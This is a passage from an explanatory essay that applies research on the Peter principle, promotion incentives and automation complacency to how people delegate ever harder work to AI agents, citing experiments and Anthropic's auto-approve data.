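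Both patterns suggest that firms are partly aware of the problem but have not solved it. Sales jobs already pay unusually well for results, yet firms still favored the best sellers for promotion. They also tended to give their strongest sellers more responsibility once promoted. New managers with twice the earlier sales had, on average, 0.12 more subordinates and teams whose members had previously sold about 20% more.

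Isabella Grabner and Frank Moers found similar caution at a single bank in 2013. According to Benson and colleagues, the bank gave current performance less weight when promoting people into jobs with different tasks. That is sensible, but a study of one bank cannot show how often other employers do the same.

### Beyond the sales floor

Benson and colleagues studied only promotions from salesperson to sales manager. Many of the firms sold expensive products to other businesses, and all used software from the same company. The data also include revenue but not profit, so a manager whose team sold less at better margins would look worse than she was.

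Selling and managing are very different jobs, so sales is a good place to look for the Peter principle but a poor guide to how common it is. Giving a coding agent longer tasks of the same kind changes the job much less than promoting a seller to manager. Putting the agent in charge of other agents would be closer to that kind of promotion.

Evidence from teaching, the source of Peter and Hull's own example, goes against the Peter principle. NCTQ (2019), an American group that studies teacher quality, describes a paper from the research centre CALDER which found that better teachers made better principals. The paper measured teachers by their pupils' learning gains and principals by the gains across their schools. It also found that teachers who became principals at the school where they had taught tended to be less effective than those who moved, so knowing a school well did not seem to help.

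Schools may be making good use of this relationship, at least in mathematics. Schwarz (2022), in *Who Becomes a School Leader?*, studied teachers of 9- to 14-year-olds in North Carolina. Teachers whose mathematics results were one standard deviation better were 33.7% more likely to become an assistant principal the following year. For reading, the difference was 7.9%.

Austin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Does Regulating Entry Requirements Lead to More Effective Principals?*, found that in six states, principals' earlier teaching or management experience was unrelated to how much they improved their pupils' results. This is compatible with the CALDER paper, because someone can have years of experience in a job without having been good at it. Together, the school studies suggest that Peter and Hull's struggling principal, B. Lunt, was an unlucky choice rather than a typical one. Whether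 success in one job carries over to another has to be checked for each pair of jobs.

Two other studies, each of a single company, look for the Peter principle without measuring a mismatch between jobs. *Job Allocation Rules and Sorting Efficiency* (Dickinson and Villeval, 2012) describes both. In one, Tim Barmby, Barbara Eberth and Ada Ma found some evidence that performance fell after promotion at a large British financial firm. They attributed two-thirds of the fall to the Peter principle, in Lazear's sense that the luck that helped people get promoted doesn't last, and one-third to weaker incentives. They could not observe luck directly, so they estimated it from the difference between a person's rating and the average for the grade.

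Pablo Acosta studied job moves at a large American corporation. People who had been promoted several times within the company were less likely to be promoted again than new hires. This fits the idea that the insiders were nearing the limits of their competence, but the evidence is indirect. The company may have hired the outsiders because it expected them to rise further.

### A laboratory test of luck

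Dickinson and Villeval ran an experiment in which they controlled the amount of luck. They recruited 190 students in Lyon, who spent seven minutes putting three letters in order from written descriptions such as "K follows D, precedes M". A computer then added a random number to each student's count of correct answers. In the three groups that used a promotion standard, students who totaled 68 or more moved up to a five-letter version, and the rest repeated the three-letter version.

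The harder version paid three times as much per point but had much lower fixed pay, so a weaker student could earn less after being promoted to it. A student would earn more from it only if she could solve about 68 or more of the easy problems.

The three groups differed only in the size of the random number. The scores in the table include luck. Dickinson and Villeval converted scores on the harder version into the easy version's units.

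| Luck in the first round | Promoted students, before and after | Other students, before and after | Students given the version that suited them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 12 points either way | 81.0 → 84.0 | 55.9 → 62.6 | 92% |
| Up to 24 points either way | 84.2 → 85.4 | 51.8 → 60.6 | 82% |
| Up to 75 points either way | 92.1 → 52.1 | 27.1 → 70.9 | 43% |

When luck played the largest role, promoted students' scores fell by 43.5%, while the scores of those who were not promoted more than doubled. The two sets of students were equally good, averaging 60.6 and 60.7 correct answers in the first round, so the standard had selected only for luck. Just 15 students in this group were promoted, so the fall narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.061), but there is little doubt about the cause because the experimenters knew exactly how lucky each student had been.

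Promoted students' scores did not fall in the other two groups, although Lazear's model predicts at least a small drop. Practice may have hidden the drop. In the group with the least luck, luck had added an average of only 3.7 points to promoted students' first-round scores. Students in a separate group who chose to repeat the easy version improved by about 8%, and a similar improvement on 77 correct answers would add about 6 points.

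Dickinson and Villeval kept the standard at 68 however much luck they added, whereas the firm in Lazear's model would have raised it. Their results therefore show what happens when an employer takes scores at face value, but not whether employers do so. Both versions of the task needed the same ability, so role mismatch did not affect the results. A simple promotion standard worked well when there was little luck and little mismatch.

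Lazear had suggested that workers who know their own ability could avoid bad promotions by choosing their own jobs. Dickinson and Villeval tested this with another 40 students, who could pick either version for the second round. Although luck was at its lowest level, only 62.5% picked the version that suited them, compared with the 92% whom the standard placed correctly. More students wrongly chose the harder version than wrongly avoided it. Students who had been unlucky in the first round were also more likely to choose the harder version, although they knew that the next random number didn't depend on the last.

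Letting students choose for themselves looked better than using a promotion standard only when luck had an overwhelming effect on scores. Dickinson and Villeval asked students in the promotion groups which version of the task they would have preferred. In the group with the most luck, 59% named the version that suited them, while only 43% were placed correctly by the standard. Students who knew how many problems they had solved could ignore the random number, whereas the standard was applied to a score that included it.

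Letting people volunteer to manage also worked badly in an experiment on management. In *How do you identify a good manager?*, Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues (2026) assigned managers to teams and controlled for each person's skill at the work. In half of the groups the person keenest to be manager got the job, and in the other half the manager was chosen at random. Teams with self-promoted managers scored 0.1 standard deviations lower, according to a passage from an earlier version that Roberto (2024) quotes on his blog. That was about as harmful as a manager whose fluid IQ, a measure of reasoning ability, was one standard deviation lower. Skill at making economic decisions predicted good management well, while demographic characteristics did not.

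## Is there ever a good reason to promote past competence?

A firm might knowingly make a strong seller into a weak manager if it gains effort or information in return. People work harder when good work leads to promotion, and the surest way to find out whether someone can do a job is to let them try it. Economists have developed both arguments for employees. Only the argument about information applies to AI agents, and how much delegation it justifies depends heavily on how much harm a failure would do.

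### Promotion as a prize

Peter and Hull saw the value of promotion as an incentive. They wrote that promoting a productive worker "serves as a carrot-on-a-stick to many other ..." (quoted in Benson et al.).

Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, turned this idea into a model. Two workers compete, and each produces μ + ε, where μ is the skill she has chosen to invest in and ε is luck. Whoever produces more receives W₁ and the other receives W₂, however close the result. The firm fixes both sums in advance. If a unit of output is worth V, the firm gets the right amount of investment by setting

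W₁ − W₂ = V / g(0),

where g(0) measures how likely the two workers are to have almost equal luck, so that a little extra skill would decide the contest. Suppose luck follows a bell curve and moves each worker's output by a standard deviation of $50,000. The winner then has to receive about $177,000 more than the loser. If luck were half as large, half that gap would be enough. Luck makes extra skill less likely to decide the contest, so the prize has to be bigger to make the investment worthwhile.

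Lazear and Rosen use this to explain why a vice-president's salary may triple on the day he becomes president, although his skills cannot have tripled overnight. His pay doesn't have to match what he produces as president, because it also motivates everyone who hopes to succeed him.

But the prize in this model doesn't have to be a different job. A firm could pay the winner W₁ in cash and keep her in her current job. The tournament therefore explains why people compete for promotion, but not why a firm would reward its best seller with a job she does badly.

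*Performance, Promotion, and the Peter Principle* (Fairburn and Malcomson, 2001) offers a reason to reward workers with promotions instead of cash. In its model, nobody can independently verify a worker's performance, so the firm relies on a manager's judgement. *Incentive Design for Talent Discovery* (Madsen, Williams and Skrzypacz, 2022) explains that workers in this model can bribe managers for better reviews. A manager loses little by selling a good rating that only brings the worker a bonus. He has more to lose if the rating brings a promotion, because he has a stake in the firm's future performance and a bad promotion will damage it.

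This protection against bribery may lead to worse matches between people and jobs. Fairburn and Malcomson find that promotions need not distort who gets which job if workers are indifferent to risk. If workers dislike risk, the firm may promote too many people (the "Peter principle effect") or too few.

Benson and colleagues list other reasons for rewarding people with promotions. A title brings status and looks good on a résumé. Pay gaps between levels can motivate staff, while large gaps between colleagues at the same level can demotivate them. Promoting on sales also gives staff less reason to fake shared credit.

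*Job Assignments under Moral Hazard* (Koch and Nafziger, 2012) shows that workers promoted into unsuitable jobs may produce as much as before because the new job leads them to work harder. The least able people at each level end up worse off, since they earn more only by putting in more effort.

### Profiting from overconfidence

Fairburn and Malcomson's argument doesn't fit sales very well, because a firm can easily verify what someone sold. In *Non-Common Priors, Incentives, and Promotions*, Fahn and Klein (2023) raise this objection and offer another explanation, in which the firm profits from workers who overestimate themselves.

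Suppose a month's work costs a salesman $1,000 in effort. If he is talented, he has a 10% chance each month of landing a special contract, and if he isn't, he has no chance. He thinks he is 50% likely to be talented, while the firm thinks he is 25% likely to be. The firm offers to pay him only when he lands a contract. He will accept a bonus of $20,000, because he thinks he has a 5% chance of earning it each month, which makes the offer worth $1,000 a month to him. The firm thinks the chance is 2.5%, so it expects to pay only $500 a month.

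Experience doesn't necessarily protect him. After a year without a contract, he has lowered his estimate to about 22% and the firm has lowered its own to about 9%. The gap has narrowed in percentage points, but his estimate has grown from twice the firm's to more than two and a half times. The firm therefore expects to pay only about $390 for a month of his effort.

This arrangement ends after a single contract, because both sides then know he is talented and his effort costs the firm the full $1,000. But the firm can promote him to a job in which his talent is again uncertain and he again overestimates it. This can be profitable even if success in the old job doesn't predict how he will do in the new one. Marginal Revolution's *The Peter Principle and exploiting overconfident workers* (2025) describes this as paying people with a promised career instead of cash, and reports that the paper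 has since appeared in the Journal of Labor Economics.

The firm promotes in response to success only if overconfidence matters more to its profits than talent does. For that to happen in the example, a talented salesman's special contracts would have to bring in less than about $667 a month on average. If they brought in more, the firm would want to keep him in his old job after a success, and might move him only after a long run of failures. Fahn and Klein cite evidence that some middle managers block the promotion of the people they value most.

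Fahn and Klein did not measure workers' confidence. They note that firms in Benson and colleagues' data favoured lone wolves, whom a book on selling describes as highly self-confident. Their model also does not allow a promoted worker to return to his old job. It shows how a firm could gain from bad matches, but not that firms promote people for this reason.

### An agent has no career

In all these explanations, the firm gets harder work, more honest ratings or cheaper labour in return for a poor match. The furniture seller gets none of these from her email assistant. She can't improve its January emails by promising it access to the accounts system in February. It has no favours to trade for a good review, and no hope of promotion that would let her pay it less. If it struggles with complaints, she may be able to buy it more computing time, but then she pays for the extra effort herself.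 The incentive argument therefore gives her no reason to promote it past its competence.

Promoting an agent can weaken incentives for the people around it. If a company gives an agent a team leader's work, its junior staff have one fewer post to compete for. Lazear and Rosen's model implies that the company would then need another prize to keep them investing in their skills.

The people who promote agents do have interests of their own, though, most obviously in saving labour. If the assistant writes 60 emails a day and the owner spends a minute reading each one, auto-approve saves her an hour a day, which may be worth a few mistakes.

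An executive may also have a target for using AI or reducing staff, and can meet it by promoting an agent whether or not the agent does the work well. In Fairburn and Malcomson's model, the manager promotes carefully because a bad promotion will hurt him later. That safeguard may be missing here, since an executive may have collected a bonus or changed jobs before anyone notices the agent's failures.

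Vendors earn more when customers use agents for more work, while customers bear much of the losses when that work goes wrong. A vendor that understands an agent's limits better than its customers do could profit from their optimism, much as Fahn and Klein's firm profits from an overconfident worker. Each new feature would add uncertainty and give the vendor another chance to sell to people who expect too much. This is only an analogy, and vendors also have a reason to hold back, since customers who lose money may leave.

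In Madsen and colleagues' model, employees choose between a safe task and a risky one, and only the risky one reveals anything about their talent. When promotions are scarce, some employees take bad risks because only an impressive result will get them promoted. Some stick to safe tasks when promotions are plentiful, even if a risky one would be worth more to the firm, because a failure could lose them a promotion they would otherwise get. Employees deciding what to delegate to an agent could face the same pressures, which would lead some to delegate too much and others too little.

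### Promotion as an experiment

The drawback of keeping workers on safe tasks is that nobody learns what else they can do. Economists call it experimentation to give up some output now for information that improves later decisions.

Antonovics and Golan (2012), in *Experimentation and Job Choice*, combined descriptions of American occupations with a long-running survey of young people to estimate how much each occupation reveals about a worker's skills. The patterns of job choice and wage growth fitted a trade-off between pay and this information. In an earlier version of the paper, they find that experimentation is most valuable when workers are young and inexperienced, but that the best amount is very small at first, rises with experience and later declines.

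Firms also appear to experiment through promotions. In *Careers in Firms*, Pastorino (2024) used one firm's records to estimate how much learning about workers' ability affects their careers. She found that this learning raises wages mainly by helping the firm put people in jobs that suit them. According to an earlier version of the paper, experimentation largely determines when promotions happen. These estimates depend on her model's assumptions, and another firm might behave differently.

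Fahn and Klein's model also shows how far experimentation can go. Suppose a firm that ignored the value of information would hire someone only if the chance that he is talented were at least 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. A firm that also values information should accept odds that are lower by a factor of

1 + a/r,

where a is the rate at which a talented worker produces successes and r is the rate at which the firm discounts the future. If talented workers succeed once a year on average and the firm discounts the future at 10% a year, the factor is 11. The firm should then hire someone with odds of 1 to 11, or a chance of about 8%. Most of these people will turn out to be unsuitable, but the firm can let them go, while it can keep a talented one for years.

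This argument doesn't depend on what the worker wants, so it applies to an email assistant too. The case for experimenting may be stronger for an agent, because it produces results faster than an employee and its owner can apply the lessons to every copy of the same model. Those lessons lose some of their value when the vendor replaces the model. But an agent with access to a company's accounts can cost it much more than an unsuccessful worker in Fahn and Klein's example, who costs the firm only the profit it could have made without him.

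### The cost of failure

Suppose the assistant's current work is worth 1 for each task it completes, and that it succeeds 95% of the time. A failure earns nothing, so the average task is worth 0.95. Harder work is worth 3 when it succeeds but costs L when it fails. If p is the chance of success, moving the assistant to the harder work pays when

3p − L(1 − p) > 0.95.

At a 70% success rate, the promotion pays only if L is below about 3.8. If an appointment is worth $5 and a well-handled complaint $15, the average failure must cost less than about $19.

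The same formula gives the success rate that the assistant needs for any cost of failure.

| Cost of a failure (L) | Success rate needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 32% |
| 1 | 49% |
| 3.8 | 70% |
| 10 | 84% |
| 50 | 96% |
| 200 | 99% |

When L is 50, promoting an assistant would be a mistake even if it did the harder work as reliably as its old work. With a 95% success rate on both, it would earn an average of 0.35 per task after promotion, down from 0.95. The standard for promotion should therefore depend as much on the loss from a failure as on the difficulty of the work. For instance, the owner should require a higher success rate on complaints once the assistant has access to her accounts.

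The calculation assumes that each harder task replaces an easy one. If the assistant can do both, giving it the harder task only has to be better than leaving that task to a person. Suppose a success is still worth 3 by that comparison. At a 70% success rate, the owner could then accept an L of up to 7. But if L is 50, the assistant still needs to succeed about 94% of the time, so being able to keep its old job makes little difference when L is large.

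When failures do little harm, a user who never sees one may be delegating too little. If L is 1, an assistant that succeeds at 70% of the harder tasks earns an average of 1.8, almost twice what it earns from the easy ones. A user who insisted on 95% success would give up about half of that value. Before delegating more, though, a user who sees no failures should make sure she isn't missing them.

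Reducing checks involves a similar trade-off. Suppose that checking a task takes owner time worth 0.2 and catches 80% of failures before they cause harm. If the assistant fails at 5% of tasks, each check prevents an average loss of 0.04 × L, so checking is worthwhile only if L is above 5. Auto-approve may therefore make sense for appointments but not for refunds, even if the assistant fails equally often at both.

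### When a trial is worth its cost

The owner usually doesn't know how often the assistant will succeed at harder work. Suppose it is equally likely to handle 90% of complaints successfully or only 50%. Her best estimate of its success rate is then 70%. If L is 5, promoting the assistant permanently is not worthwhile, because a 70% success rate justifies promotion only when L is no more than 3.8.

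A trial period can change the answer. The assistant works at the next level for a limited time, while the owner checks its work and can easily move it back. Suppose she has 100 tasks to give it. She gives it complaints for the first ten and continues with complaints only if it handles at least eight of them well. On average, the trial leaves her about 3.5 worse off than keeping the assistant on appointments. A good assistant has a 93% chance of passing, and a poor one has a 5% chance. The table compares the whole plan with using the assistant only for appointments.

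| What the owner can do | Average gain or loss over 100 tasks |
|---|---|
| Notice every failure and take the work back | +44 |
| Notice half of the failures and take the work back | +6 |
| Notice every failure but not take the work back | −35 |

If the owner misses half of the failures, a poor assistant has a 53% chance of passing, and most of the gain disappears. If she can't take the work back, the result of the trial changes nothing, and she has made the permanent promotion that looked like a bad bet at the start.

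When she notices every failure and can reverse the promotion, what she learns from a trial also makes promotion worthwhile at a larger L. If she requires nine successes out of ten, the trial is worthwhile for any L up to about 10.6, compared with 3.8 for a permanent promotion. Above 17.5, even an assistant she knew to be good would not be worth promoting, so identifying one could not justify a trial.

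With an L of 50, failures on ten complaints would cost her an average of 150 before she decided. Taking the work back afterwards would not recover that money. She could afford the experiment only if she could also undo the failures, for instance by cancelling a mistaken refund before it left her account.

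## Why do people take early success as evidence about harder work?

The furniture seller expects her AI assistant to handle complaints well because it books appointments well. She would reason the same way about a new employee, and with people this often works because human abilities tend to go together in familiar ways. Someone who can solve college physics problems can almost certainly do long division, and someone who is patient with hauliers will probably be patient with customers.

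An AI system's abilities don't go together the way a person's do. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) tries to explain why a model can answer one question correctly and then give a confident wrong answer to another that looks much the same. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that current models lack some of the abilities behind human performance, such as common sense and awareness of their own limits, and that people's intuitions about how AI generalizes from task to task are therefore badly wrong. Two studies from 2024 began to measure those intuitions.

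### Hard for people, hard for AI

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose that people judge AI as examiners judge pupils. An examiner assumes that each pupil has a level of ability and each question a level of difficulty. Solving a hard question is then strong evidence of high ability, because weak pupils rarely manage it, and failing an easy one is strong evidence of low ability. The trouble is that people also assume that AI finds the same things difficult as they do. In the model, the difficulty they perceive is

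δ = λδ_H + (1 − λ)δ_A,

where δ_H is how difficult the task is for humans, δ_A is how difficult it is for the AI, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree of projection. At λ = 1, people expect AI to struggle with exactly what people struggle with.

Dreyfuss and Raux collected 414 multiple-choice questions from school mathematics tests and measured each question's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. The average adult answered 67% correctly. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT answered 82% correctly, and it missed roughly a fifth of the questions at every level of human difficulty. The 911 participants who predicted its results expected it to get about 90% of the easiest questions right and about 65% of the hardest, so they overestimated it on easy questions and underestimated it on hard ones.

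Participants then saw ChatGPT's answer to one question and reconsidered its chances of correctly answering a different, hard question. A correct answer raised their expectations more if the first question was one that people found hard. The study's estimates imply that success on a question from the hardest tenth raised expectations by about 13 percentage points more than success on one from the easiest tenth.

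People therefore treat an easy success as comparatively weak evidence about harder work, which should make them slower to delegate harder tasks. But someone who raises the difficulty in small steps always has a recent success that was nearly as hard as the next task. Projecting human difficulty onto an agent also misleads people about work that looks easier. An assistant that summarizes a long haulage contract in a minute has done something most people find hard, so its owner may not think to check whether it noticed that a customer has two addresses.

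Experience only partly corrects this. Dreyfuss and Raux had 117 other participants assign 60 mathematics questions to either a human or an AI and told them the result each time. The AI answered 66% of the questions correctly whether people found them easy or hard, while humans got 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones right, so the best policy was to use the AI only for the hard ones. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants ended up giving it every question, compared with 15% when it appeared as a neutral "black box". The mistake made little difference in this experiment, since using the AI for 20 questions, half of them easy, would yield 13.2 correct answers on average, compared with 14.4 under the best policy. It would matter far more if a wrong answer did real damage.

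In one theoretical model, some people assume that tasks that are hard for humans are also hard for AI. They use AI for everything or for nothing, because if it beats humans at one task, they conclude that it is more able in general. If AI improves, they adopt it too late and then use it too widely. This resembles an escalation, but it is a prediction of the model and doesn't come from tracking people's use of AI over several years.

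People also expect AI to choose as they would. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), a laboratory experiment, found that this expectation was about as strong for AI as for other people, but that people predicted the AI's choices less accurately than other people's.

### Judging a model by one answer

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) covered a much wider range of work, with 79 kinds of task including law, moral philosophy and logic puzzles. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered another question, and revised their estimate. Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 of these judgements.

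For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one didn't change anyone's estimate of how it would do on the other. Vafa and colleagues therefore searched for pairs where it did, and trained a small language model to predict when people would revise their estimates. Averaged over many random pairs, the predicted chance of a revision was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. In one example, a correct answer to a basic question about colour was unlikely to change what people expected on a complex chemistry question, but a wrong answer was more likely to change it.

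They also show that people can get worse results from a better model. Suppose that one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which students learn first. Anyone who has taken those courses will expect the second model to manage all three. If she gives it equal amounts of each, a third of its answers will be wrong. The first model's user can see that it does only arithmetic, so she will give it nothing else and get no wrong answers, even though the second model is at least as good on every question.

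Vafa and colleagues then compared eight real models with the beliefs people would probably form about them. Their score runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes misplaced confidence more heavily as errors become more harmful. For a user who relies on any answer she thinks at least 50% likely to be right, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569, and the much smaller Alpaca lowest, at 0.466. For a user who insists on 99%, because an error would do her 99 times as much harm as a success would do good, Alpaca scored highest, at 0.392, and GPT-4 lowest, at 0.379.

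The second gap is tiny, and the beliefs in this comparison were the small language model's predictions, based on seeing a single answer. All eight models are also old. The result gives some evidence that greater capability does not automatically make delegation safer, but less evidence that any particular model is dangerous to rely on.

### Carrying confidence into a different task

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tested how people judge a familiar system when it takes on new work, using 240 participants and a simulated assistant. The assistant was right 30% of the time about grammar, 60% about travel plans and 90% about pictures. Participants did ten rounds of each task, in random order. In each round, they chose whether to answer themselves or let the assistant answer, and then saw the correct answer.

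Participants who finished one task 10 points more confident in the assistant began the next about 3 points more confident. Biswas and colleagues count any carry-over as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. That seems too strict for real assistants, since performance on different tasks is often correlated, and a correlation of 0.3 would justify a carry-over of about this size. More worryingly, participants carried over their impression of the assistant. Its actual accuracy in the earlier task made no further difference to their confidence at the start of the next one once the analysis accounted for that impression.

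Participants also revised their beliefs only about half as much as their own starting assumptions implied. Suppose the furniture seller believes that her assistant will handle 80% of complaints well, and holds that belief as firmly as if she had already seen ten results. The assistant then handles only three of the next ten well. She should lower her estimate to 55%, but if she revises it by only half as much as she should, it will still be about 68%. Slow learning also limits how much confidence grows after a run of successes, so it delays promotions as well as demotions. It does the most harm when somebody starts out too optimistic.

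### Less checking and a better record

Automation complacency is the tendency to monitor a system less closely once it seems reliable. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem, that people who supervise automated routine work get less of the practice they need to step in when it fails. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) summarizes the trade-off as better routine performance but a weaker human response to failures. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseeing agents itself weakens the abilities oversight requires.

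Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 12 regular users of AI for *Looks Fine to Me*. One described checking the system's work at first and then stopping: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." They then gave 36 people six short programming tasks to do with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round the agent wrote one correct program, one with a fault that the built-in checks caught, and one with a fault that they missed. They warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

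Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden faults. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the finished program at 4 or 5 out of 5. They did some checking beyond the compulsory test in 65 of the 71 cases, but much of this checking could not have revealed the fault. For example, one program was supposed to keep a customer's balance but ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again might not expose this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. In five cases, participants produced evidence of the fault but did not recognize it.

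Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden faults and beginners fixed 17%, though there were only a few people in each group. People with more experience of AI agents did no better than others. An owner who promotes an agent to work she couldn't do herself is therefore likely to notice fewer of its mistakes.

A visible failure made participants more careful, but perhaps not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came immediately after a visible failure. When the agent completed one task correctly between the visible failure and the hidden fault, they fixed 1 of 11. Only six people were in the second situation, so Dissanayake and colleagues call this result suggestive. It fits older research on automation, including a 1993 study by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues that they cite, but a study with six short tasks cannot show how checking declines over months of success.

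Missed faults count as successes, so checking less makes the track record look better, which then seems to justify checking even less. The table uses invented figures for the furniture seller's assistant.

| What the assistant does | Tasks that really succeed | Failures she notices | Success rate in her track record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointments, with every draft read | 95% | 80% | 96% |
| Complaints too, with some drafts read | 90% | 40% | 96% |
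| Refunds too, with auto-approve on | 80% | 20% | 96% |

The real failure rate quadruples, but the record stays the same because the failures she doesn't notice rise from one to 16 in every hundred tasks. If her promotion standard were a 95% success rate, the assistant would appear to meet it each time. She could follow her rule, draw only reasonable conclusions from the record, and still promote the assistant too far.

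### When a known risk becomes normal

Complacent users miss problems because they have stopped looking, but people can also see a problem, survive it, and decide that it was never serious. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had found damage to the rubber seals in the booster rockets after earlier flights, although the design allowed for none. Because those shuttles had returned safely, the organization came to treat some damage as acceptable and judged each new flight by the ones before it.

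The same thing could happen to the furniture seller with refunds. She intends to approve every refund herself, but one busy afternoon she lets the assistant pay a $40 refund without asking. Nothing goes wrong, so $40 becomes the limit for refunds without her approval, and the next exception is $90. She now judges the risk of the $90 refund against the $40 limit, which was itself an exception, rather than against her original rule.

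Surviving a risk is some evidence that the risk is small, but for rare disasters it is very weak evidence. If one refund in a hundred led to a ruinous loss, a person who paid fifty refunds would still have a 61% chance of avoiding one. They would need to pay about 300 refunds without such a loss to be 95% confident that the risk was below 1% per refund.

Vaughan's case concerns one organization under unusual pressures, and it cannot show how often the pattern occurs among people who use AI agents. But it describes a kind of escalation that the experiments on beliefs leave out. Delegation can escalate without anyone overestimating the agent if the person in charge stops treating a known departure from the rules as a departure.

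### Quitting too early, and learning

Success does not always lead to more trust, and visible errors often do a great deal to stop an escalation. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes experiments that Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues published in 2015, in which people were especially averse to an algorithm's forecasts after seeing it perform, even if they had seen it beat a human forecaster. Researchers call this algorithm aversion. People who react this way never reach the later stages of an escalation, and may give up a tool that would have served them well.

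Some errors discourage people from using an AI more than others do. Dreyfuss and Raux showed about 900 current or expecting parents real mistakes by a chatbot that gives parenting advice. The answers were all equally useless, but some were closer to mistakes a person would make. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, for instance, advice on where to install it is useless but understandable, while a recommendation for baby food is bizarre. Among parents who saw the more understandable mistakes, 49% later chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 39% of those who saw the stranger ones. Dreyfuss and Raux describe the chatbot as highly accurate overall, so the stranger mistakes probably put people off a useful tool.

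*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) found a milder reaction. In the experiment, 577 Americans saw an AI tool make ten attempts to draw diagrams, of which one, three or five failed. They then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn $0.50 if it succeeded. The average bids were $0.27 after one failure, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. If participants had expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate they had just seen, its value to them would have been $0.20 lower after five failures than after one, but their bids were only $0.06 lower. The comparison is rough, because bids also depended on how well people thought they could instruct the tool. It suggests that people learned slowly from the failures, as in Biswas and colleagues' experiment, and did not rush to abandon the tool.

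Failures on easy diagrams did not reduce bids significantly more than failures on hard ones. This goes against the idea that people punish AI for failing at what humans find easy, although participants' general expectations of AI did fall further after the easy failures. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may tolerate an unfamiliar pattern of errors if the pattern is clear. For example, a calculator is very unlike a person because it can only do arithmetic, but people know when to use one.

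People can also learn an AI system's limits if the feedback is good enough. In Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment with 60 questions, 73% of participants who used the black box and 55% of those who used the humanlike version found the best policy. They had unusual help, because colours marked the two kinds of question and they learned each result immediately. Dissanayake and colleagues told participants after the first round which of their programs had failed. Participants then fixed 51% of hidden faults, up from 28%. They checked about as often as before, but their checks were better targeted. Some of the gain may have come from practice, and participants were just as confident as before when they missed a fault.

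These experiments differ mainly in what the user sees. People learn if results arrive quickly, the correct answer is known, and they can tell the types of task apart. They are more likely to abandon a tool after an obvious, strange mistake, particularly if they have little experience with the tool and have an alternative. Overconfidence lasts longest when the work looks finished, checking it takes skill or time, and the harm appears late or falls on somebody else.

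All of these conditions can occur with one assistant. If the furniture seller's assistant books a delivery for the wrong day, the customer will call and the seller will learn from the mistake. If it answers a question about a sofa with a recipe, she may switch it off. But if it refunds $400 instead of $40, the customer has little reason to complain, and the seller will probably count the refund in the assistant's track record as another settled complaint.

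## Do users and organizations give agents ever harder work?

People seem to give AI agents harder work and check them less over time, at least in programming, where most of the data come from. It is much less clear that earlier successes are the reason, because over the same months the agents improved, new users arrived, others left, and some employers told their staff to use AI more. The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which can see how customers use its products but also earns more when they use them more.

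### Less checking

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks the user to approve each action unless the user changes the settings. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions of experience used full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions. This share rose gradually to over 40% by 750 sessions.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users (a turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops). Anthropic attributes this to a change in how people supervise. A user who approves every action can refuse a bad one before it happens and so rarely needs to interrupt, but with auto-approve, the user has to step in while the agent is working.

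This makes the rise in auto-approve look less like neglect, but interrupting doesn't fully replace approving. Claude classified the reasons for 500,000 interruptions, and only about a third were to correct the agent or supply missing technical details. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users stopped it because they had all the help they needed. The figures also don't measure whether anyone was watching the other 91% of turns. And because an interruption comes after the agent has started to act, it may be too late to stop an email, though a badly written function can still be fixed.

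The users with the most sessions on the curve are also unusual. The curve covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. These users may have been more inclined from the start to let an agent run.

Anthropic also measured how long Claude Code worked in each turn before stopping. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 minutes in early January, then declined somewhat. The median stayed at around 45 seconds. Anthropic suggests that the decline came from a doubling of the user base and from people returning to narrower work tasks after holiday hobby projects.

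A long turn does not necessarily mean a hard task. *AI Agent Autonomy*, a jellyfishresearch analysis of Claude Code data from companies that use Jellyfish's software, describes one agent that ran for over three hours because it was waiting for automated tests to finish. The analysis also found that people were active for less than a third of the time in 83% of the longest turns, compared with 9% of ordinary ones. Part of that gap exists because the same amount of activity is a smaller share of a longer turn. Two minutes is 40% of a five-minute turn but only 2% of a 100-minute one.

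*DoubleAgents* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that invites seminar speakers and settles dates with them by email, much as the furniture seller's assistant does. Ten people used it in a simulation on two consecutive days. Their comfort with letting it write and send emails by itself rose from about 3 to 4.3 on a seven-point scale, but hardly changed for emails that asked a speaker to clarify something. Those emails require someone to notice what is unclear, and one participant said they usually fell outside the plan.

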